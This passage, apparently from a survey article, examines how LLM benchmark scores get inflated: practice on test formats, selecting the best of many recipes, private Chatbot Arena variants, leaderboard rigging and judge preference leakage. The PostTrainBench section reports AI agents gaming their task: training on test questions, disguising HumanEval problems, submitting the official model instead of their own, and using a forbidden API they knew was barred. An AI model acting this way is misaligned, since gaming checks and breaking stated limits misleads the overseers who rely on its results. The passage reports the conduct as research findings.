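Practice also changed how ability seemed to grow with scale. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance up to about 10²² FLOPs and then rose. Once these models had trained on 64,000 practice examples, their accuracy began rising at around 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a twentieth of the compute. The smaller models had evidently learned some of the material but couldn't yet apply it in the test's format.

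### Testing the explanation

Equal scores after fine-tuning don't prove that the newer models had been trained more on this kind of task, because heavy fine-tuning might also erase real differences between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to create the gap themselves. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice data and kept the originals as a control group. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. The larger gap fits the explanation, since every copy had been trained on the task and perhaps not every newer model had. Fine-tuning both groups after that reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

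This shows that the adjustment can remove an advantage known to come from practice, though it might also remove some other advantages. Fine-tuning did not erase all differences between models, since those with more pretraining compute still scored higher afterwards and the regression fitted better than before.

The second check changed the format of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a commonsense test, normally use cloze evaluation, in which the prompt contains only the question and the model's answer is the candidate to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, listing the options and asking for a letter, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice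 data removed most of that lead. Converting MMLU to cloze form reduced the gap on that benchmark to under a point.

If newer models had memorised leaked questions, we would expect them to do better in both cloze and lettered formats. The advantage appeared only when they had to choose a letter, which suggests that they were better at multiple choice and didn't know much more. Cloze isn't a neutral measure either, since *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested did consistently better on some tasks in cloze form and on others in lettered form.

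The results were less clear-cut on newer benchmarks. Newer models led older ones on all five that the team tried, and the same fine-tuning almost entirely removed the lead on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test. But it reduced the lead by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and the remaining leads were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data was a poor match, since MMLU Pro offers ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant, though some of it may still be real progress.

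A causal version of the analysis estimated that a model's recency had zero effect on its GSM8K score once practice was accounted for, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so a true improvement of five or six points would be compatible with the result. The analysis also assumes that practice stops helping after a certain amount and that the fine-tuning took every model to that limit. There is strong evidence that practice explains most of the apparent progress on these two benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out other progress.

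### Giving every model the same preparation

The adjustment became a general method called train-before-test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks:

1. Take a benchmark that comes with at least 1,000 training examples separate from its test questions.
2. Fine-tune every model on those examples for five passes, trying three learning rates, and keep the version that does best on a separate validation set.
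3. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.

The team repeated this for every combination of model and benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. To see whether the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, they used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

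The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 without preparation and 0.76 with it, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time without preparation and 88% with it. Even tests of the same skill disagreed a good deal without preparation. The average τ between the two maths benchmarks was 0.55, and it rose to 0.84 with preparation.

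The fine-tuning itself could have produced the agreement, so Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that didn't depend on it. They computed each model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, on web pages and papers from 2025 that none of the models could have trained on. Base models' perplexity rankings before any fine-tuning closely matched their benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order seems to reflect something already present in the base models. The average τ was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, which the team attributes to instruction tuning making perplexity worse while improving benchmark scores.

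There are two reasons for caution. First, the team dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models did not improve, so the results cover only tests on which the method works. Second, some disagreement between benchmarks may be useful. If one model is better at medicine because its developers chose better medical texts, a ranking that hides this leaves out something a hospital would want to know.

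Fine-tuning can hide differences between very small models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), 16-million-parameter models trained on data spread across many holders had perplexities from 216 to 384. After full fine-tuning, their scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, all lay between 50.0 and 53.1. Models this small may be unable to do the tasks well however they are pretrained, so the result is more a warning against comparing very small models after fine-tuning than evidence against the method in general.

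### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, so evaluators who fine-tune models before testing them must choose other data, and their choice can change the results considerably. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

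Their alternative trains the model on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. ("Alignment" in the title means fitting the model to the task, not making it safe.) The first of two stages uses reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer to teach the model the expected format. In the second, the model answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards the attempts that match its most common answer. If 20 of 32 attempts at a problem end in 14, training rewards those 20 even if 14 is wrong.

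Wang and Heckel's method is meant to guard against contamination, but it trains models on test questions, which could itself cause contamination. To check this, they trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and found nearly the same accuracy on both. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, from 0.58 to 0.91.

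They then applied it to published recipes for improving mathematical reasoning. Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. After all of them had gone through the two stages, the gap almost disappeared. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters shows how large the effect can be:

| MATH500 accuracy | Base model | After the Oat-Zero recipe | Difference |
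|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.6% | 50.0% | 49.4 |
| After equal preparation | 40.5% | 46.3% | 5.8 |

The reported scores came from the recipes' own papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the other scores in a single set-up, so different test conditions could explain part of the change. One family of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after preparation, which suggests that its recipe added something the base model couldn't quickly pick up. These models had learned by imitating the worked reasoning of a much stronger model.

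Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The second stage partly supports this, because a majority vote brings in no outside answers and mostly makes the model more consistent in giving answers it could already reach. But their preparation consists of a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like some of the recipes under test. A base model that catches up may therefore have learned the format, or to reason more reliably in the same way as the models it is compared with.

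*How2Everything* (2026) suggests that format does not explain every such gain. In its benchmark, models write step-by-step instructions for practical tasks, and an LLM judge scores them. The researchers applied one recipe, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, to Olmo 3 7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. If the model were only learning a format, early checkpoints should have gained about as much as late ones. Supervised fine-tuning roughly fit that pattern, adding between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every stage. But the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points at 10% of pretraining to 20.3 at the end, so it depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

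### Which model is better, and which has more potential

Preparation is legitimate, and users get the model as its developer released it. If one company has taught its model to answer questions well and another hasn't, the first model is more useful today, and a ranking that removes the difference seems to penalise good work. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely accept that preparation is legitimate. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than 2,000 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers didn't ban such training afterwards. It became a normal way to prepare, and the researchers would likewise let every model practise.

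The objection holds for someone who wants to use a model as released, who should test it in that form. It doesn't apply to someone choosing a base model to train further, who needs to know how good the model could become, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. For the Llama model in the table, the Oat-Zero version is far better to use as it stands, but the two versions are fairly close as starting points for further training on maths.

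Even a user who only cares about the released model has reason to discount some of the gains from practice. Practice at picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer can put a model ahead on MMLU without making it more helpful to someone who asks a chatbot open questions. The user should test the model on work that resembles their own. Zhang and colleagues reply that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that without preparation, models rank differently even on similar benchmarks.

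Giving two models the same task training before a test suits tests of ability better than tests of alignment, because alignment recipes are usually meant to change how a model behaves on release. If an evaluator fine-tunes both models on honest answers before an honesty test, the training may erase the difference that their recipes produced. The result would show how easily each model can learn to be honest on that test, but little about how honest it was on release. A fairer way to compare alignment recipes is to start both from the same checkpoint and test the finished models without further training.

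### What equal preparation costs

Fine-tuning the 56 models in the original study took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, while running the tests took about 400. In Wang and Heckel's comparison on GSM8K, testing a model with 0.6 billion parameters directly took 19 minutes. Supervised fine-tuning followed by the test took 32 times as long in total, and their own method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that an evaluator can save some of this computing time by using fewer benchmarks, because the benchmarks' rankings agree more after fine-tuning.

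Data can be a harder constraint than computing time. If a developer has trained a model on private data, outsiders may be unable to give rival models equal preparation. The reinforcement learning version needs no training set, but it relies on a majority vote, which works poorly for code because two correct programs can look quite different. It also needs the first stage on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and Heckel skipped that stage on a clinical benchmark, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because identical answers always match the majority vote.

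Some commercial developers also don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and Zhang and colleagues tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters. In the first version of their paper (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), they recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they present it as a complement to testing models as released.

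## Choosing a recipe by checking the same benchmark many times

A developer who tries many versions of a recipe on one benchmark and keeps the top scorer can report a score that is too high, even if the training data contains no test questions or practice material.

### The arithmetic of keeping the best score

Suppose a team tries 20 equally good recipes. Each produces a model that would answer 50% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and the team tests each model on 500 of those questions. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true 50%, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. By luck, some models will score 48% and others 52%.

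If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth. The winner should therefore score about 54.2%, which makes it look 4 points better than it is. On a fresh test it would fall back to about 50%. The inflation grows slowly with the number of recipes, and it halves when the test has four times as many questions:

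| Recipes tried | Winner's expected error, in standard errors | Inflation on 500 questions | Inflation on 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

In practice the errors aren't independent, because every recipe faces the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores go up together, and this has no effect on which recipe wins. Only the part of the error that differs between recipes matters. If the errors of any two recipes have a correlation of ρ, then:

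inflation = *m* × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Here *m* is the number from the second column of the table. Recipes that start from the same checkpoint tend to get many of the same questions right and many of the same questions wrong. If two models with 50% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 87.5% of the questions, ρ is 0.75, and the inflation for 20 recipes falls from 4.2 points to 2.1.

Real recipes also differ in quality, so selection favours better recipes as well as lucky ones. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 recipes have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the same as the standard error, and the errors are independent. The winner will score about 6 points above the average recipe, of which about 3 points will be a real improvement and the rest luck.

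### When each attempt builds on the last

These calculations assume that the team chose all its recipes in advance. In hillclimbing, each new version depends on how earlier versions scored. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can overfit much faster.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in *The Ladder* (2015). A competitor takes a test of 500 true-or-false questions without reading them. They submit 100 sheets of random answers, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them into one sheet using the majority answer to each question. The best single sheet would score about 56%, but the combined sheet would score about 60%. With 400 sheets, the best would score about 57% and the combined sheet would score 69%. On any other test, the combined sheet would score about 50%.

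Their defence, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a competitor's new score only if it beats that competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The competitor then learns very little from small differences. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar idea to data analysis in general. An analyst checks a result on the training data against a holdout set, which is data kept aside for testing. If the two agree closely, the mechanism returns only the training result. If they don't, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. Neither method helps when developers can download the questions and answers and run the test themselves, as they can with most public benchmarks.

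The historical record is more reassuring than the theory. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If years of tuning had mainly fitted models to the old test, we would expect the most recent ones to have lost the most, and they did not. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and a hidden part decides the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

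One reason to expect more trouble with language models is that many of their tests are small. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is only 0.2 points, and the best of 20 equally good models would look about 0.4 points too good. The same calculation gives 7 points for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, and 17 points for AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30. Correlated errors would reduce all of these figures. Averaging several runs also helps. Lambert reports that rerunning the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench ten times made a noisy test very stable. But averaging only reduces the randomness in a model's answers, and can't correct for a recipe that happens to suit AIME's 30 problems.

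Language model developers also have more freedom to change their training data than ImageNet researchers, most of whom trained on the same images. Developers can read the questions a model got wrong and add data aimed at those weaknesses. Lambert points out that labs don't disclose which public benchmarks they tuned on and which they held back, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of this went on.

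### Keeping some tests unseen

Tülu 3 is an exception. Its developers divided their benchmarks into a development set, which they used to make decisions about the recipe, and an unseen set, which they ran only after the recipe was finished. The two sets covered similar skills. For example, MMLU was a development test for knowledge, and the harder MMLU Pro was its unseen counterpart.

The improvements from the recipe's later stages mostly carried over to the unseen tests. The clear exception was following precise instructions, where models scored far lower on new kinds of instruction than on the public test IFEval. Developers who checked only IFEval would have missed this. The same institute later held back several benchmarks, including MMLU Pro, while developing the base models for OLMo 2.

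This design keeps developers from choosing a recipe by its scores on the unseen tests, but training on a format that both sets of tests share, such as multiple choice, can still raise scores on both. After the developers publish their results, anyone working on the next recipe can tune it on the previously unseen tests too.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, has no fixed list of questions. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and assumes *i* beats *j* with probability *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). A language model that leads another by 100 points on the Arena's scale should beat it about 64% of the time.

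New questions make memorisation harder, but a company can still test several models and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Companies could withdraw a variant without publishing its score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

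To see how much this could help, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena, which runs the site, disagreed with much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) states that any provider could test unreleased models under a policy published in March 2024. It also points out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can publish the higher of two scores.

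The main dispute is over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two inconsistent simulated figures, a rise of about 100 points from 10 variants and one of about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated an effect of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

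Calculation supports LMArena on how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. To gain 100 points by choosing the best of ten variants, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Voting noise is far too small for that, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is good, but a company that chooses among 27 variants by these votes gets the one that Arena voters prefer, which may not be the best for its other users.

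Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues found that a company with three variants on the site received more than three times as large a share of the Arena's prompts as it did with one. These prompts are useful because people repeat them, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. With no Arena data, the model beat a Llama model of similar size 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the mix, it won 49.9% of the time, while its MMLU score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena noted that an LLM judge decided these contests, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain in human votes. The model improved greatly on Arena prompts and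 not on MMLU, though MMLU tests something rather different.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. The site has done neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, still lets providers test multiple variants and withdraw them. If a company tested a model privately before release, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. How well this works depends on whether the old votes still count. If a score combines 3,000 votes from before the selection with 2,000 from after it, an 11-point bias shrinks only to about 7 points. A score based on new votes alone would have no selection bias.

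### How many tests a developer must beat

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of those tests a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. It treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a test is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate first.

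The best way to climb a leaderboard by training on its tests depends on how the leaderboard combines scores. With a simple average, the best strategy is to train on the tests where the model has the most room to improve. Suppose a model averages 60% across ten tests and the leader averages 70%. The model needs 100 more points across the ten tests to catch up, and raising two tests from 50% to 100% would provide them. Mean win rate is harder to manipulate. It is the share of rival models that a model matches or beats on each test, averaged across tests, so once a model matches or beats every rival on a test, a higher score there adds nothing.

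Gordienko and colleagues applied this to 22 models on MMLU, treating its 57 subjects as separate tests, and to 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. For the median model, the number of tests needed was:

| Rule for combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority (as good as each rival on at least half the tests) | 29 | 12 |
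| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Models already near the top need to train on fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU with a simple average, 14% of the models could do so by training on at most five subjects, although this figure is very uncertain because there are so few models.

The team also proved that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. This offers little practical protection, since they solved these real cases exactly with standard software. The calculation assumes that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and leaves every other score unchanged, so actual manipulation would usually take more effort. Mean win rate also has the drawback that a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. For this reason HELM, which originally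 used it, ranked models by average score in a version released in 2025.

### Letting an AI agent search for the recipe

Human developers can try only a limited number of recipes, but AI agents can now do the search themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do it. An agent gets a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 processor. It must find or create training data, write the training code and submit a finished model. Each agent repeats this for every combination of four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover maths, science, coding, writing, health advice and function calling (producing correctly formatted commands for software tools).

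The agent may run the benchmark's scoring script as often as time allows, and the final score comes from the same benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 checked its model on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, trained again, and checked on 150 problems again, so it was selecting on almost the whole test. The rules allow this, but they forbid training on the test questions, altering the scoring script, and submitting a model other than the one provided.

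In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models it started from scored 7.5%, and the developers' official instruction-tuned versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The remaining 5 points came almost entirely from the function-calling benchmark, BFCL. On average across the other six benchmarks, the agent's models did slightly worse than the base models given examples.

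Agents did beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues caution that Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had only one benchmark to improve. PostTrainBench scores each finished model only on its target benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the 89% would carry over to a different test of function calling.

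Some agents broke the rules. In a later batch of runs, an LLM judge that inspected the agents' code flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the cases, in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 trained on GPQA itself, with a comment in its code to "repeat the data multiple times to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 put HumanEval problems into its training data with slightly altered function names. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official one. Agents often knew the rules they were breaking. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate data, then used it hours later. Runs that the judge flags receive the base model's score, but the judge can miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules.

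One kind of flagged behaviour is close to ordinary recipe development, in which developers study a model's errors and add data to address them. Opus 4.6 looked up, by number, which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data for those exact failures. This is a problem because the same questions determine the final score. An agent with a separate development set could do the same thing without compromising the test.

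People also disagree about what the benchmark measures. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the score as reflecting "broad post-training competence". The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that the score depends heavily on finding a strong recent model whose published reasoning an agent can use as training examples. Reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model is hard in ten hours on one processor, so copying a better model is the most promising strategy. According to shash42, the two leading agents at the time of writing, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most runs. The developers of the world's best model have no stronger one to copy, so a high score is weaker evidence of AI improving itself than it may seem. Rank and colleagues' analysis partly supports this criticism, since every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning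 and few tried anything else.

Researchers now train models to do better on PostTrainBench itself. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 practice tasks in which an agent trains a model to do better on a dataset. They recorded strong models working on such tasks, removed runs in which the model cheated or failed to improve the score, and fine-tuned two smaller models on the rest. The larger one's score on an updated version of PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up but below the top score of 36.4, from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

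The agents had help in reaching these scores because Gao and colleagues downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had found in published PostTrainBench runs. This spared the agents part of the search that shash42 considers decisive. The two fine-tuned models also improved on a shorter version of the benchmark, but that version shares three of the original's four base models and four of its seven target benchmarks. A better check would be to have the agents train an unfamiliar base model for a benchmark outside the original seven.

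## Graders that share a source with the training signal

GPT-4 rated the answers in the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and developers often test models trained on this dataset with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark whose standard judge is the closely related GPT-4 Turbo. Suppose both versions of GPT-4 give slightly higher scores to answers that end in a bulleted summary, even when the summary adds nothing. Preference optimisation on the dataset would then teach a model to write these summaries, and the judge would score the model higher for them. This can happen without any test questions leaking into the training data, so a search for leaked questions would not detect it.

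A judge may also favour answers from its own model family even if it played no part in the training. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes this bias in the judge from the reuse of related signals for training and testing, which it treats as a flaw in the experiment because the gains may disappear when an independent judge marks the answers.

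### How the popular judged benchmarks work

Papers that propose new preference-optimisation methods mostly compare them on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Picks the better of the model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | Compares the model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 | Win rate |
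| MT-Bench | 80, in eight categories | Rates the model's answer directly | Average mark out of 10 |

AlpacaEval 2 normally uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. Arena-Hard has the most elaborate procedure, which *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The judge writes its own answer to the question, reasons step by step, and then rates on a five-point scale which of the two models' answers is better. It does this twice with the order swapped, so that any preference for the first answer cancels out. The benchmark turns the resulting 1,000 judgments into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does with human votes.

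*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) and *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) report results on all three, and *ConfPO* (2025) reports results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) again uses all three, and *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench for its main comparison.

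Scores with the same label often come from different tests. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization* replaces the usual judge with GPT-4o. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) takes AlpacaEval's questions but compares each model with its instruction-tuned starting point, a much weaker opponent than GPT-4 Turbo. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, ran AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, which shows how much the choice matters. They compared their own method, UIDPO, with SimPO, a popular variant of DPO:

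| Length-controlled win rate | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 45.8% |
| The same model after SimPO | 51.9% | 60.8% |
| The same model after UIDPO | 49.0% | 63.2% |

SimPO appears to add 26 points with one judge and 15 with the other. The ranking of the two methods also reverses between judges, but Li and Xu put the error at around 2.5 points, so neither lead is strong evidence that one method is better. The Llama judge may have favoured a Llama model's answers, or it may have rated GPT-4 Turbo's lower.

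### Measuring preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tried to isolate the effect of a shared source. They distinguished three ways the model that generates training data can be related to the judge. The two can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model, the "student", on each set of answers. It then compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the three large models as judges. For students A and B and their related judges, the leakage score is:

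leakage = ½ × [(*W*ₐ − *M*ₐ)/*M*ₐ + (*W*ᵦ − *M*ᵦ)/*M*ᵦ]

Here *W*ₐ is the win rate that A's related judge gives A, and *M*ₐ is A's average win rate across the two judges. *W*ᵦ and *M*ᵦ are the same quantities for B. If the students are evenly matched on average, a score of 23.6% means that each student gets a win rate of about 62% from its related judge and 38% from the other.

That was the average result for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B as the student. With a larger Qwen student it was 27.9%. For the same two students, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, but only −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. The measure depends on disagreement between the two judges, so it can't detect any bias GPT-4o and Llama share, and a score near zero doesn't prove that they are fair.

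The size of the effect depended on how closely the data generator and the judge were related:

| Data generator and judge | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older judge | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitating whole answers. Li and colleagues also tested a set-up closer to an ordinary alignment recipe, in which the large model only picks the better of two answers and DPO trains the student on those choices. Leakage in this set-up was 5.2%, equivalent to each judge giving its student about 53% of the wins instead of 50%.

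A bias like the one Li and colleagues measured is too small to explain the usual gains. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.8% to 19.2%. Such a bias would account for a few of those points at most. If the rest of the gain also overstates the improvement, the more likely reason is a preference that most judges share.

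The leakage seems to come largely from style. Judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained on the answers was right 82% of the time about which of the three students had written a given answer. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising only the wording reduced leakage less. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on questions without one right answer, such as writing tasks.

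Correcting a biased judge proved harder. On human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4 wrongly sided with models trained on its own outputs 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly sided against them. Neither changing the prompt nor paraphrasing the answers helped. Calibrating the judge's scores on a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

### What judges reward

Feuer and colleagues looked for preferences that LLM judges share. They had Arena-Hard's judge give a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall verdict, then compared the scores of a range of models, mostly versions of Llama 3 8B. Averaged across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

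The correlations, including the 0.999 for style, don't establish how much weight each criterion carries in the verdict. One judge produced all the scores together, and a judge that rates an answer highly overall may raise its style score as well. Correctness also correlated strongly with the verdict, so its influence is hard to separate from that of style.

The team's second experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers. Starting from the top-scoring model's responses, the researchers made one alteration throughout and measured how much of the model's score it cost:

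| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A judge that deducts only 13% for an important falsehood measures honesty poorly. But the false version changed a single fact in what was often a long answer, while the sarcastic version changed every sentence. A human reader in a hurry might have missed the false fact too.

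Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark with checkable answers. Eight models are too few to be confident about the difference. The standard 95% confidence interval for the LiveBench correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which includes 0.81.

To measure alignment without a judge's overall preference, the team assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, 152,380 test items in all. They cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The researchers then took three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and trained each further with DPO on UltraFeedback. The changes, in points, were:

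| Fine-tuning data before DPO | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

In every case the judged score rose the most, and world knowledge fell. The instruction-following changes are within the margin of error. We would expect this pattern if DPO mainly taught the models to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, since a version of GPT-4 both rated the training data and judged the test. We would also expect it if DPO made answers clearer or better organised, which SOS-Bench hardly measures. SOS-Bench is also an imperfect measure of alignment because it uses world knowledge as a proxy for honesty, and a knowledgeable model can still mislead people.

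### Newer judges

The judges in these experiments are now old. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same prompts to two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and to five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted how many verdicts changed when they altered something irrelevant, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

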